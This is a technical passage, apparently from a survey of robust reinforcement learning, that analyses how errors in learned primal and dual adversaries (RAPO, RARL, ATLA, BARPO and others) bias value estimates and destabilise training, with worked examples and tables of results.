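These networks differ from RAPO's most visibly in output size. RAPO's network predicts one number per state–action pair for any robot, while on Ant an action adversary has to output 8 numbers and an observation adversary 111. A larger output gives the adversary more ways to do harm, but it also makes the most harmful one harder to find. ATLA's results in the tests by Nakanishi and colleagues are consistent with this. On the three smaller robots, ATLA beat a regularised PPO policy trained without an adversary, but on Ant it scored 2,408 to the PPO policy's 3,196, even with twice as many steps.

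Reliance on the critic divides the designs less neatly. A dual adversary depends on it completely, because tilting shifts probability towards the next states to which the critic assigns the lowest values. If the critic does not yet assign a low value to a posture that leads to a fall, even the correct η for that critic will not make the posture more likely. The adversaries in RARL and ATLA learn from rewards that the policy actually loses, so they can discover such a weakness by trying it. VALT, M2TD3 and RAMBO lack this advantage because they train the adversary through the policy's critic. The action method relies on Q_adv in the same way.

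The main argument for the dual is its coverage of the uncertainty set. Kim and Sreenath object that primal methods can miss models that lie between the candidates, and that they can rely on extreme samples and so become unstable and over-cautious. The first objection applies less to RARL than to methods that sample models, because RARL's network can output any force within its limit. RARL can still miss cases, since training may settle on one style of attack and forces on the feet cannot imitate every modelling error. M2TD3's improvement from one candidate to five is direct evidence that a learned primal adversary can miss the worst case. Missing it makes training too optimistic, whereas a wrong η makes the dual bound too pessimistic.

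An advantage of the primal design is that a simulator can run its perturbed world. The engine applies the force or changes the mass, so the rollouts contain the falls and recoveries that the adversary causes, and the policy trains on the worst-case visits that the robust policy gradient requires. RAPO lacks these visits because it collects its rollouts in the nominal simulator. Some primal methods lack them too. The action method runs the policy with clean commands, and VALT collects data with uniform noise in place of its adversary. On Ant, collecting all of the data under perturbation made VALT-SOFT too pessimistic to train properly, and an even mix of clean and perturbed observations worked better.

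A related claim is that primal adversaries can plan over long horizons, for example by unbalancing a robot slightly over several steps before toppling it. A dual adversary with an accurate robust critic does this too, because V already includes the effect of later attacks. The primal adversary has an advantage when the critic is poor or when the disturbance must stay the same throughout an episode.

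Kim and Sreenath compared RAPO with RARL. In one task, a quadrotor carried a load on a cable along a set path, with a heavier load, a longer cable and stronger disturbances than in training. RAPO's average tracking error was 9.4 cm and it never crashed, while RARL's error was 15.2 cm and it crashed in 25% of episodes. But RAPO, unlike standard RARL, also trains on a collection of simulators with different parameters. PPO with randomised parameters and no adversary had an error of 14.6 cm and crashed in 12% of episodes, so exposure to varied parameters could account for part of RAPO's lead. The crash rates also need some caution, because Kim and Sreenath report using 20 episodes, but 12% of 20 is not a whole number.

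## Bias from an imperfect adversary

When a network solves the inner problem imperfectly, the direction of the resulting error depends on what the network outputs. A wrong dual parameter makes the agent's value estimates too low, while a poorly chosen force or false observation makes them too high.

### Dual errors are pessimistic, primal errors optimistic

The pessimism of a wrong prediction η̂ extends from a single critic target to the whole value function, because lowering the value of any next state never raises a target. Kim and Sreenath also prove that the Bellman update remains a contraction for any positive η the network assigns to each pair. With the policy and the network held fixed, repeated updates therefore converge to a single value function. It lies at or below the robust value in every state, so the policy is guaranteed to achieve at least this value under any model in the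 uncertainty set.

A primal adversary gives no such guarantee, because the return under its perturbation is at or above the return under the worst one.

The earlier coin example, where ε = 0.1, η* = 0.943 and the robust value is 0.280, shows that the bias can go in either direction. At half of η*, the average of V under the tilted distribution is 0.384, which is too high, while the dual formula gives 0.230, which is too low.

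The guarantee therefore depends on putting η̂ into the formula. An algorithm that instead samples next states from the tilted distribution can err in either direction. At twice η*, the sampled average would be 0.132, because the tilted distribution then lies outside the uncertainty set.

The guarantee also depends on the term −ε/η. RAPO's main text includes it in the critic's target, but the detailed listings in its appendix leave it out. Without it, even a perfect η* gives the coin a target of 0.386, well above the robust value.

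### How much value a wrong η costs

Kim and Sreenath's argument that the loss is quadratic in the error of η relies on φ being concave, which is false in general. The bound itself can be proved without concavity, by integrating the slope of φ:

φ(η*) − φ(η̂) = ∫ (ε − KL(p_t ‖ p̂)) / t² dt, from t = η̂ to t = η*

The divergence equals ε at η* and has slope t · Var(V), with the variance taken under p_t. Let Var_max be the largest such variance between η̂ and η*. If η̂ is below η*, the numerator is then at most Var_max (η*² − t²)/2, and integrating gives

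φ(η*) − φ(η̂) ≤ Var_max (η̂ − η*)² / (2η̂)

The same steps with the signs reversed give the same result when η̂ is above η*. If V lies between m and M, its variance is at most (M − m)²/4. Replacing η̂ in the denominator with the smallest η the algorithm allows, η_min, then gives Kim and Sreenath's bound, (M − m)²(η̂ − η*)²/(8η_min).

The division by η̂ matters a great deal. If V is normally distributed, its variance is the same at every η and the bound is exact. With η̂ = kη*, the loss is

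σ√(2ε) · (k − 1)² / (2k)

where σ√(2ε) is how far the robust value lies below the mean. An η that is 10% too high wastes about 0.5% of that distance, and one that is wrong by a factor of two in either direction wastes 25%. An η that is wrong by a factor of ten wastes about four times the whole distance.

The bias depends on the ratio of η̂ to η*, which can be far from 1 even when the network's absolute error is small. In the earlier walking example, η* was about 4.5 in mid-stride and 0.022 at a bad landing. An error of 0.02 makes no practical difference in mid-stride, but at the landing it adds a bias of 1.9 if η̂ is too high and 34 if it is too low. Training the network to predict log η would be a natural way to control the ratio.

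These one-step losses accumulate along the agent's path in the tilted model, so errors matter most in the states the adversary steers the agent towards. If the loss is at most c for every pair, the value function is too low by at most γc/(1 − γ), which is 99c at γ = 0.99. A loss of 0.001 per step could therefore make the value function too low by about 0.1.

### The gradient is less forgiving

Small errors in η barely affect the value, because φ is flat at its peak. They do change the tilted probabilities, whose derivative with respect to η is proportional to the gap between V and its tilted average, which is generally not zero.

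For the coin, raising η by 0.1 above η* lowers the probability of V = 1 by about 0.02 and the value by about 0.001. With an error of 0.01 in η, the probability changes by about 0.002 and the value by 0.00001. Making the network ten times more accurate therefore reduces the error in the value a hundredfold, but the error in the probability only tenfold.

The policy gradient depends on these probabilities, because it needs states visited under the worst-case model. The envelope theorem allows the algorithm to treat the adversary's choice as fixed, but only at the exact solution. Ablin, Peyré and Moreau (2020), in *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum*, compared three ways to compute the gradient when the inner solution is approximate:

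- The analytic method inserts the approximate solution into the envelope formula. Its error is proportional to the error in the solution.
- The automatic method also differentiates through the solver's steps. Its error shrinks almost twice as fast, if the solver is gradient descent on a strongly convex problem.
- The implicit method adds a correction from the implicit function theorem. Its error is proportional to the square of the error in the solution.

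*Enhancing Hypergradients Estimation* (2024) gives the general condition behind these results. The error is second-order if and only if the gradient formula's derivative with respect to the inner solution is zero, in which case the paper calls the formula super-efficient.

The analytic method uses the network's η in the envelope formula. Differentiating through the network would not help much, because the network isn't built to make its output change correctly as the policy changes. The implicit method usually takes a lot of computation because it solves a linear system as large as the inner solution. Here the inner solution is the single number η, so solving the system takes one division, and the correction has the same first-order effect as a Newton step on η. In the coin example, one Newton step on the KL condition changes the prediction from 1.043 to 0.946 and reduces the error in the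 probability from 0.020 to 0.0005.

When training is noisy, the difference between the methods does not disappear with more training. Ablin and colleagues analysed an inner solver that uses stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size, so it never fully converges. The remaining error of the analytic gradient is proportional to the square root of the step size, so halving it requires a step size four times smaller. The errors of the other two methods are proportional to the step size itself. The analysis assumes strong convexity, which a neural network does not satisfy, but constant learning rates are common in reinforcement learning.

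This conflicts with a claim in RAPO. Kim and Sreenath compare the average of a bounded quantity over the true worst-case visits with its average over visits in RAPO's tilted model. They bound the difference by a sum of five terms, in which an error of δ in η contributes c₅δ². The appendix they cite for this bound is about dividing a KL budget between the choice of simulator and the choice of next state, and does not derive it.

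The coin gives a counterexample to the δ² term. Suppose each outcome leads to a different state, where the agent then stays. Errors of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 in η change the share of visits to the better state by amounts roughly proportional to 0.02, 0.002 and 0.0002. No constant multiple of δ² can bound the effect of all such errors, so the contribution should be of order δ. The full inequality may still hold, because it includes a term in √ε that does not shrink as the network improves. In that case, the √ε term would be large enough to cover the error, so the inequality would not be evidence that the error is small.

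Because RAPO collects its rollouts in the nominal simulator, the error in η affects only the critic's targets. The second-order result applies to these targets if they include the term −ε/η.

### Finite samples push the estimate upwards

The lower bound holds when the expectation in φ is exact. Averaging over m sampled next states instead makes the estimate too optimistic, as noted earlier, because of Jensen's inequality for the logarithm. For a fixed η and large m, the size of the bias is approximately

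χ² / (2ηm)

where χ² is the variance of exp(−ηV) divided by its squared mean. For the coin at η*, this is about 0.10/m, or 0.006 with 16 next states.

An exact solver applied to each sample adds further optimism. It chooses the η that gives the highest value for that sample, and the average of these maxima is at least as high as the maximum of the averages. A network whose only inputs are the state and action cannot adjust η to the sample unless it memorises the data. The table shows the average estimate for the coin.

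| Next states per pair | Exact solver on each sample | η fixed at η* | η fixed at twice η* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.390 | 0.337 | 0.343 |
| 4 | 0.323 | 0.308 | 0.285 |
| Unlimited | 0.280 | 0.280 | 0.240 |

With few samples, the exact solver is the most biased of the three. With four sampled next states, the smallest number in RAPO's sensitivity tests, an η twice as large as it should be gives almost the right value because its pessimistic error nearly cancels the optimistic error from sampling. With two, the sampling error is larger and the estimate is too optimistic even with the wrong η. An accurate value estimate therefore does not show that the adversary is accurate, and improving the network while keeping m small could make the estimate worse.

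Kim and Sreenath suggest subtracting c_m/η as a correction, with c_m of the order √(log(1/ξ)/m), where ξ is the allowed probability of failure. This has the same effect as increasing the radius from ε to ε + c_m. Taken at face value, the formula gives c_m = 0.43 for 16 next states and a 5% failure probability, so a radius of 0.1 becomes 0.53. For the coin at η*, the correction subtracts 0.46 to offset an average bias of 0.006. The correction is this large because it also protects against an unlucky sample, but it would change the problem the agent is solving. They also mention estimating the margin by bootstrap, which means resampling the same next states to see how much the estimate varies. This might give a more proportionate margin.

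### Lower bounds can reverse a ranking

Errors in η generally differ between actions, so the resulting bias can change which action appears best. A bias that lowers all action values equally does no harm, because a policy improves by comparing actions.

Suppose one action gives the coin and another gives a guaranteed payoff of 0.25. The coin is better, with a robust value of 0.280. If the network predicts η = 2η* for the coin and η = 20 for the guaranteed payoff, the coin scores 0.240 and the guaranteed payoff scores 0.25 − 0.1/20 = 0.245. Both scores are valid lower bounds, but the agent picks the worse action.

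The mistake can also make the agent prefer the gamble. A certain payoff needs an infinite η, which a network that varies smoothly between actions is unlikely to predict. If the certain payoff is 0.35 and the network gives both actions the coin's η* of 0.943, the certain payoff scores 0.244 and the coin 0.280. The agent then gambles even though its value estimates are pessimistic and the safe action is better in the worst case.

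With a primal adversary, the policy also tends to exploit the errors. An action looks better than it is when the adversary has missed its weakness, so the policy moves towards that action. Dual errors instead make the policy avoid actions with badly predicted η, and it may then collect little data to correct the prediction.

### The KL residual as a test

An algorithm can check a prediction η̂ without knowing η*, using only the next-state values it already has. At the correct finite η, the tilted distribution has a divergence of exactly ε, so the residual ε − KL(p_η̂ ‖ p̂) should be zero. A positive residual means that η̂ is too small, and a negative residual means that it is too large.

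Kim and Sreenath turn the residual into a bound on the lost value:

loss ≤ (M − m)² / (8 η_min³ σ_min⁴) · (ε − KL)²

Here σ_min² is the smallest variance of V under the allowed values of η. The constant can be very large, about 11,000 if η for the coin may lie anywhere between 0.1 and 2. At η̂ = 1.043, the residual is −0.02 and the bound on the loss is about 4, although V never exceeds 1 and the actual loss is 0.001.

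Combining the primal and dual estimates gives a more useful check. When the residual is positive, the tilted distribution lies inside the KL ball, so its average of V is an upper bound on the robust value, while φ(η̂) is a lower bound. The distance between the bounds is the residual divided by η̂. For the coin at half η*, the robust value must lie between 0.230 and 0.384. When the residual is negative, the tilted distribution lies outside the ball, but mixing it with the nominal distribution, with weight ε/KL on the tilted one, brings it back inside. At η̂ = 1.043 this gives a range of 0.279 to 0.300. Kim and Sreenath recommend monitoring the difference between the dual and primal values, but do not use it to bound the robust value in this way.

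The residual cannot detect every error. When next states are sampled, it measures only how well η̂ fits the sample, so an η fitted perfectly to four unrepresentative next states still passes the test. It also does not test whether the critic's values are right.

RAPO uses the residual in AdvNet's training loss, but penalises only predictions that are too large. The rest of the loss is the average critic target, which training reduces. If the target includes −ε/η, training moves a small η in the wrong direction, because reducing φ pushes η further towards zero, where the lost value is unbounded. The appendix version omits that term and pushes η upwards until the penalty takes effect, but its target is no longer a lower bound.

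The listings also show RAPO using bisection to move the prediction onto the KL budget before computing the target, which could make these errors irrelevant. If the search can adjust the prediction in both directions and runs to convergence, the target uses the exact η for the sample. This removes AdvNet's error from the target, but it also loses most of the computational saving that AdvNet was supposed to provide. If the search only corrects predictions that exceed the budget, the small values, which are more dangerous, remain.

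### Where the amortisation gap comes from

A network's output can be worse than the true optimum because the network is too limited to represent the solution, its training is incomplete, or it meets states unlike those it trained on. Measurements from work on variational autoencoders help to distinguish these causes. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) compares the encoder's output for each image with the result of a separate optimisation for that image. It splits the total error into the approximation gap, which remains even with the best distribution in the chosen family, and the amortisation gap, which is the further error from using the encoder.

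| Images | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-10, simplified to 3 bits per pixel | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The units are nats (natural-log units of probability), and the encoder outputs a Gaussian with independent dimensions. The amortisation gap was larger than the approximation gap on the two harder datasets. An exact KL dual has no approximation gap, because exponential tilting gives the true worst case. A primal adversary can have one, for example when forces on a robot's feet cannot reproduce the effect of a change in its mass.

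The encoder's limited capacity accounted for part of the amortisation gap. Widening its hidden layers from 200 to 500 units reduced the gap from 1.34 to 1.11 on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. In a separate test on MNIST, Cremer and colleagues kept the decoder fixed and trained a new encoder with no hidden layers, and the gap was 43.22. A dual network's task is easier in one respect, because it outputs one number instead of the 100 that describe a 50-dimensional Gaussian, but its output can change abruptly between states.

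Incomplete training harms RFQI, whose network outputs a threshold for the total variation dual. By default, RFQI takes 1,000 gradient steps on this network in each update, which Cui and colleagues reduced to 100, 10 and 5 on the lunar lander task. With 5 steps, training time fell from 238 minutes to 12, but performance dropped sharply even in the unmodified environment. DR-SAC needed only 5 steps, which they attribute partly to its KL loss being easier to optimise. DR-SAC's network may also have an easier function to learn, because the correct β is close to zero for every pair when the simulator is deterministic and the autoencoder is accurate.

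Errors in unfamiliar states are harder to fix by enlarging the network. Cremer and colleagues found that the encoder overfitted more than the decoder, and that a larger encoder did worse on held-out images than a more flexible family of distributions. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues for restricting the encoder's capacity for this reason, but acknowledges that too little capacity widens the gap on the training data. RFQI and DR-SAC avoid much of this problem because they use the dual network only at recorded pairs. RAPO predicts η for new rollouts before training on them, and these rollouts keep including unfamiliar states as the policy changes.

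The same measurements could be made in robust training by freezing the critic. Bisection on large samples would then give the total gap, training the network further would show how much of that gap was due to incomplete training, and testing on held-out states would show how well the network generalises. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes a remedy, which is to refine the network's output for each data point. For a KL dual, one or two Newton steps may be enough.

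### When small errors are not second order

The quadratic bound requires a smooth objective with its optimum at a finite η. A deterministic payoff violates this condition because the best β is zero, the edge of the allowed range. The lost value is then εβ̂, which is proportional to the error in β. The loss can also be linear in the error of RFQI's threshold. For the coin with ρ = 0.1, the dual objective is 0.4t for thresholds t between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.1 in that range loses 0.04 of value. When values have a continuous distribution, the objective is curved and small errors lose less.

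The worst case lies at such an edge more often for primal adversaries, because the most harmful push is frequently the strongest one allowed. Suppose a robot's return is 90 − 100u under a push of size u, with a limit of 0.2. The worst return is 70, but an adversary that outputs a push of 0.18 gives an estimate of 72. Halving the error in the push only halves the error in the return. If the worst push lay inside the range and the return near it were 70 + 500(u − 0.1)², the same error of 0.02 would change the return by only 0.2. Clipping can help at an edge, because it turns any output above 0.2 into exactly the worst push.

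A larger danger is that the adversary chooses the wrong edge of the allowed range, as M2TD3 can when it keeps only one candidate. An action adversary for Ant, which has eight motor commands, has 256 combinations of extreme values. Even if the network finds the most harmful perturbation near its current one, the return may be far above the true worst case.

Ablin and colleagues exclude both situations by assuming a unique optimum inside the allowed range. The KL dual has a single peak, so a search cannot get stuck at a wrong local optimum, but the optimum can still lie at the edge of the range. For a primal adversary, a small gradient shows at most that no slightly different perturbation would be much worse.

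## Stability when the policy and the adversary learn together

The correct η* keeps changing during training because it depends on the critic's values, which change whenever the critic or the policy does. A network that could learn η* perfectly on a frozen critic may therefore stay wrong for a whole run.

### Tracking a moving optimum

Suppose the optimum moves by v between updates, always in the same direction, and each update of the network closes a fraction α of the gap. If the gap is e just before one update, it is (1 − α)e + v just before the next. It settles at

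e = v/α

The value lost depends on the ratio of η̂ to η*, so the gap between them is best measured in log η. Suppose the spread σ of next-state values grows by 1% per policy update, as it might early in training. Since η* is roughly inversely proportional to σ, log η* falls by 0.01 with each update. With α = 0.05, the lag in log η is 0.2, so η̂ is 22% too high. For normally distributed values, the resulting loss is about 2% of the distance between the mean and the robust value. With α = 0.01, the lag is 1, η̂ is 2.7 times η*, and the loss is 54% of that distance.

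Lowering both learning rates by the same factor does not help, because v and α shrink together. The network has to learn fast relative to the policy, but a fast network also follows the noise in its training signal. If the target for log η has a standard deviation of 1 at each update, the noise adds about α/2 to the squared error. With v = 0.01, the total error is lowest near α = 0.074, with a typical size of about 0.24.

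The drift can be sudden. If a change in the policy turns a safe mid-stride state into a bad landing, σ may jump from 0.1 to 20, which lowers log η* by 5.3. At α = 0.05, the network then needs 64 updates to get back within 0.2 of the new value. A primal adversary's optimum can jump even when the policy barely changes, as it does between the heavy and light bodies in the leg-stiffness example.

### A bound on dual-parameter drift

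A bound on v does exist for a simpler problem. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) studies policies that use past records to decide who should receive a treatment, such as job training. An adversary reweights the population within a divergence ball. For a KL ball, Mandal uses the two-variable form of the dual and bounds how far the best pair of variables moves when the policy changes.

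The proof has two steps. Changing the treatment probabilities by Δ on average changes the slope of the dual by at most a constant times Δ. The dual is also strongly concave, which means that its slope changes by at least a fixed amount per unit of distance, so a small change in slope can move the peak only a short way. With high probability, for a large enough dataset, the movement is at most

1024 M⁷ / (β₀⁴ κ⁴ ε³ σ₀²) · exp(1 + ε/κ + 4M/(κβ₀)) · Δ

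Here M is the range of outcomes, β₀ is a lower limit on the best β, κ is the smallest probability of either treatment in the records, and σ₀² is the variance in the size of the treatment effect. The bound is linear in Δ, as required for a tracking argument, but the constant is very large, about 6.5 × 10¹¹ for a problem scaled like the coin (M = 1, β₀ = 1, κ = 0.5, ε = 0.1, σ₀² = 0.25).

The lemma also applies only near the end of training, when both policies are already close to the best one. In this example, they can disagree with it on at most about 3% of people. The lemma requires β* to stay above β₀ and the effects to vary, and both conditions fail when a deterministic simulator produces a single next state. Its setting also has no critic, so it leaves out how changing the policy in one state changes the values of all the states that lead to it in reinforcement learning.

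Mandal's argument fails for CVaR, the average over a fixed share of the worst outcomes, because CVaR's dual is neither smooth nor strongly concave. RFQI's total variation dual has the same weakness. Suppose V is 0 or 1 and ρ = 0.1. When the probability that V = 0 rises from 89% to 91%, the best threshold jumps from 1 to 0. At first, keeping the old threshold leaves the dual objective only 0.01 from its optimum, but the error becomes large if the probabilities keep moving and the network does not catch up.

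### What the contraction result leaves out

RAPO has two adversaries, which change alongside the policy and the critic. AdvNet supplies η, and the second adversary reweights the collection of simulators under its own KL limit. The two adversaries' limits share a total budget.

Kim and Sreenath's contraction result covers only the critic, with η̂ and the policy held fixed. If η̂ changes between updates, the values that the critic converges to change too. If they change by at most w in any state between updates, the critic's error settles at no more than w/(1 − γ), or 100w at γ = 0.99. This bound is the lag formula with α = 1 − γ.

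Nor does convergence of each part separately imply that they converge together. Let c be the critic's error and h the network's, and suppose each update replaces them with

c ← 0.99c + 0.03h and h ← 0.95h + 0.03c

Either error dies out if the other stays at zero. Together they grow by about 0.6% per update.

A KL dual is partly protected from this feedback. If the critic's target includes the term −ε/η, small errors in η barely change the target, so the coefficient of h in the first equation is close to zero. The policy can still disturb the critic even when η̂ is exact, because every policy update changes the robust values that the critic estimates.

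### Cycling

Gradient training can also fail when both players see exact gradients. The standard example is f(x, y) = xy, where the policy picks x to raise f and the adversary picks y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both take a gradient step of size h at the same time, then

x ← x + hy and y ← y − hx

Each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + h². With h = 0.1, the pair circles the solution about once every 63 steps, and its distance from the solution doubles about every 139 steps. If the adversary instead responds to the new x, the pair keeps circling at a roughly constant distance. A robot trained this way could learn to resist pushes from the left, then forget how once the adversary switches to pushing from the right.

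An exact inner loop stops the circling. With y limited to the range from −1 to 1, the worst-case return is −|x|, so the policy moves steadily towards zero and then oscillates across the kink there. Another solution is to penalise large |y| by adding cy²/2 to f, which turns the outward spiral inward when c exceeds h. Entropy regularisation can add curvature of this kind. Kim and Sreenath list it among RAPO's stability measures, along with budget scheduling.

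### Divergence in a linear system

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, analysed RARL's alternating training on a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The state x obeys

x′ = Ax + Bu + Cw

where u is the policy's action and w the adversary's. The policy minimises the sum of Qx² + R_u u² − R_w w², so the adversary can push as hard as it likes but pays for each push. Both respond in proportion to the state, with u = −Kx and w = −Lx, so training adjusts just two numbers, K and L.

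In the one-dimensional example, A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, Q = R_u = 1 and R_w = 2.0736. Each step multiplies the state by 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L, so the system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The solution is K = −5.50 and L = 0.88.

Without an adversary, any K between about −8.2 and −3.8 keeps the system stable, but the adversary's problem has a stable solution only for K between about −6.7 and −4.9. K = −4.6 is outside this narrower range. At L = 0 the factor is 0.63, so the system is stable, but when the adversary trains against this fixed policy, L rises until the system becomes unstable at about L = 2.47. Even a step size of 10⁻¹⁰ does not prevent this, because there is no best L to converge to.

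The second failure starts from a robust policy inside that safe range, K = −6.6, and occurs when each player is fully optimised in turn. The adversary converges to L = −2.56 within its 100 steps. The policy then trains against this fixed L and destabilises the system. At this L, the adversary's penalty of 13.6x² per step is subtracted from the policy's cost and far exceeds the state cost of x². The policy can therefore lower its total cost without limit by letting the state stay large.

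A double loop fixes this by training the adversary to convergence for each policy, from a stabilising start such as L = 0, before the policy takes one small natural gradient step. Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that if the first K is in the safe range, every later K stays there and the error after N policy steps shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They also found that a single adversary step per policy step worked well from a safe start, as did simultaneous updates with equal step sizes. But some intermediate numbers of adversary steps failed, so adding steps is not a reliable fix.

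To find a safe starting point, they used finite-difference gradient steps to reduce the H∞ norm, the largest factor by which the system can amplify a disturbance. The norm has to be below 1, and at K = −4.6 it is about 1.33. From the new starting point, alternating single updates converged quickly.

RARL limits the size of the adversary's forces instead of penalising them, so the second failure would not occur there in the same form. The first failure is more general. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, argue that for systems that are hard to stabilise, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable policy. An adversary that becomes much stronger than the policy also biases the training data, because a robot that falls immediately gathers no experience of walking.

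### Overfitting to one adversary

A stable training run can still produce a policy that is robust only to the adversary it trained with. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) tested for this by freezing each trained policy and training new adversaries against it. They compared their own method, ROLAH, with ordinary training, RARL with a single adversary, and RAP, a 2020 method by Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues that samples uniformly from a population of adversaries. ROLAH trains several adversaries and uses the average return against the k most harmful. The table gives normalised returns against the new adversaries.

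| Task | No adversary | RARL | RAP | ROLAH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

On HalfCheetah, RARL scored 0.76 under random action noise but only 0.19 against a new adversary, barely better than a policy that had never faced one. On Walker2d it gave no protection. RAP helped clearly on Hopper, less on HalfCheetah and not on Walker2d. Its return on Walker2d was only 0.43 even without disturbance. ROLAH had the highest average on all three, although some of the spreads are wide (0.24 ± 0.36 for RAP on HalfCheetah).

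Averaging over a population gives little weight to its most harmful members. Dong and colleagues found that updating all of ROLAH's adversaries, instead of only the k worst, made ROLAH much less robust on Hopper, even against its own adversaries. One possible reason is that when only the k worst are updated, the others preserve old attacks that the policy might otherwise forget how to resist.

Their theory is less convincing. They state that the number of fixed adversaries needed for accuracy δ grows only in proportion to 1/δ. But the theorem behind this shows that a sufficiently varied set has at least that many members, so it sets no upper limit. Covering four force components at ten levels each, for example, takes 10,000 combinations. With learned adversaries, the true worst case is the same for any herd size, so any benefit of a larger herd comes from searching better. The search also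 takes a lot of computation, since each iteration tests every adversary in the herd twice.

### Traps that better tracking cannot remove

Some failures would remain even if the adversary were exact at every update. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, give a small example:

f(θ, ω) = θ²ω² − θω

The policy picks θ to raise f and the adversary picks ω to lower it, both between −2 and 2. The solution is θ = ω = 0, where f = 0. But both gradients are also zero wherever θω = 0.5, where f = −0.25. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that, in the limit of small steps, gradient training that starts with θω above 0.5 ends on this curve. The same holds for extragradient, which takes a trial step and updates using the gradient there, even though it stops the cycling on xy.

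Solving the inner loop perfectly would not help either. Whenever |θ| > 0.25, the adversary can bring f down to exactly −0.25, so the worst-case return is flat there and the policy has no gradient to follow.

Their remedy is Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every gradient step and averages the results. They prove that two noisy steps from the bad curve lower the expected value of θω. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at θ = ω = 0.71, the expected value falls from 0.5 to about 0.49. They describe this as moving closer to the solution, but θω is also zero at θ = 2, ω = 0, where the adversary can still lower f to −0.25. Without the limits on θ and ω, the expected squared distance from the solution rises in this example from 1 to more than 1.8. In their simulations, which used much less noise, the method did escape the curve.

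The experiments covered eight robot tasks, with an adversary contributing 10% of each motor command during training. The Langevin version was more robust to changes in mass and friction than the gradient and extragradient versions, and it succeeded on an inverted pendulum where an earlier method had failed. However, it had 24 combinations of noise settings to choose from on each task, compared with six for the others. Langevin training without an adversary also worked about as well as, or better than, ordinary gradient training with one, so the noise itself, rather than a better solution to the game, may account for much of the benefit.

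Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, argue that strong adversaries create additional points where training can get stuck. They study false observations too small to change the best action. Under this assumption, the best ordinary policy is also the best robust policy. Yet ARPO, their name for PPO trained against the strongest adversary, earned much less than ordinary PPO when there was no attack.

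Their explanation is that moving from a poor robust policy to a good one may require passing through fragile policies. The strongest adversary barely lowers the return of a robust policy but drastically lowers that of a fragile one, so the fragile policies form deep valleys in the return that gradient steps do not cross. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, training ended at a poor solution from about a third of starting policies.

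The BARPO method replaces the adversary that minimises the return with one that maximises the KL divergence between the policy's actions on the true and false observations. This adversary changes the policy's behaviour as much as possible, whether or not the change is harmful. The full version also mixes in the ordinary PPO objective. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return over six attacks.

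| Task | PPO | ARPO | BARPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

The new adversary accounts for a good part of the gain. Without the added PPO objective, BARPO's attack-free returns were still 75% to 156% higher than ARPO's, and its worst-case returns were 4% higher on Hopper and 61% to 209% higher on the other tasks.

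The valleys are a plausible explanation, but the evidence for them comes mainly from the toy problem. The two adversaries also differ in more than strength, since minimising the return requires value estimates, which are poor early in training, while the KL adversary needs only the policy. BARPO finds its perturbations by Langevin search rather than with an adversary network, so these results are more relevant to the choice of inner objective than to amortisation.

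Li and colleagues also prove a bound relevant to amortisation. If the inner solution has a fixed error δ, the average squared policy gradient after K updates is at most a term that shrinks as 1/√K plus a term proportional to δ. The second term does not shrink with more training. Reducing δ therefore lets the policy settle closer to a point where the gradient is zero, but that point may still be a poor policy. The proof assumes that the adversary's objective is strongly convex near its solution, which rules out cases where the adversary itself gets stuck.

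### Choosing a remedy

The usual remedies address different failures.

| Remedy | What it helps with | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher learning rate for the adversary | Lag | Follows noise more closely |
| Extra adversary steps | Lag, cycling | Makes an unprepared policy fail sooner |
| Warm start for the adversary | Cost of each inner solution | Keeps it near an old local optimum |
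| Warm start for the policy | Early destabilisation | Ordinary training may not produce a safe start |
| Budget schedule | Early destabilisation, possibly traps | Adds drift |

Taking extra adversary steps per policy update reduces the lag. In the first example, five steps would close 23% of the gap instead of 5%, cutting the lag from 0.2 to 0.04. The extra steps need fresh samples, or the network fits the same noise more closely.

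An amortised adversary keeps its weights between updates, so each update starts from the previous solution. This works well for a KL dual, which has a single peak, but is riskier for a primal adversary, which may keep refining an old attack. To reduce this risk, the double loop for the linear system can restart the adversary from zero each time, and M2TD3 replaces candidate parameters that are rarely the worst.

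A budget schedule like DR-SPCRL's keeps the adversary weak while the policy is fragile, which a higher learning rate or extra steps cannot do. But the schedule also moves η*, which is roughly proportional to √ε. If ε grows by a constant percentage per update from 0.001 to 0.1 over 1,000 updates, log η* rises by 0.0023 per update, and a network with α = 0.05 lags by about 0.05. A schedule that starts at 0.0001 and adds 0.0001 per update reaches the same final ε in the same time, but its first step moves log η* by 0.35.

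## Learned and exact inner solutions compared

An exact solver can't lag behind the critic, because it works from the current values every time. The usual objection is that it takes too much computation. Cui et al. and Kim and Sreenath both trained a version of their agent with a numerical solver in place of the network, so their results are a natural check on that objection.

### The pendulum experiment

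Cui and colleagues trained ordinary SAC, DR-SAC, and a version of DR-SAC that solves for β separately at each state–action pair.

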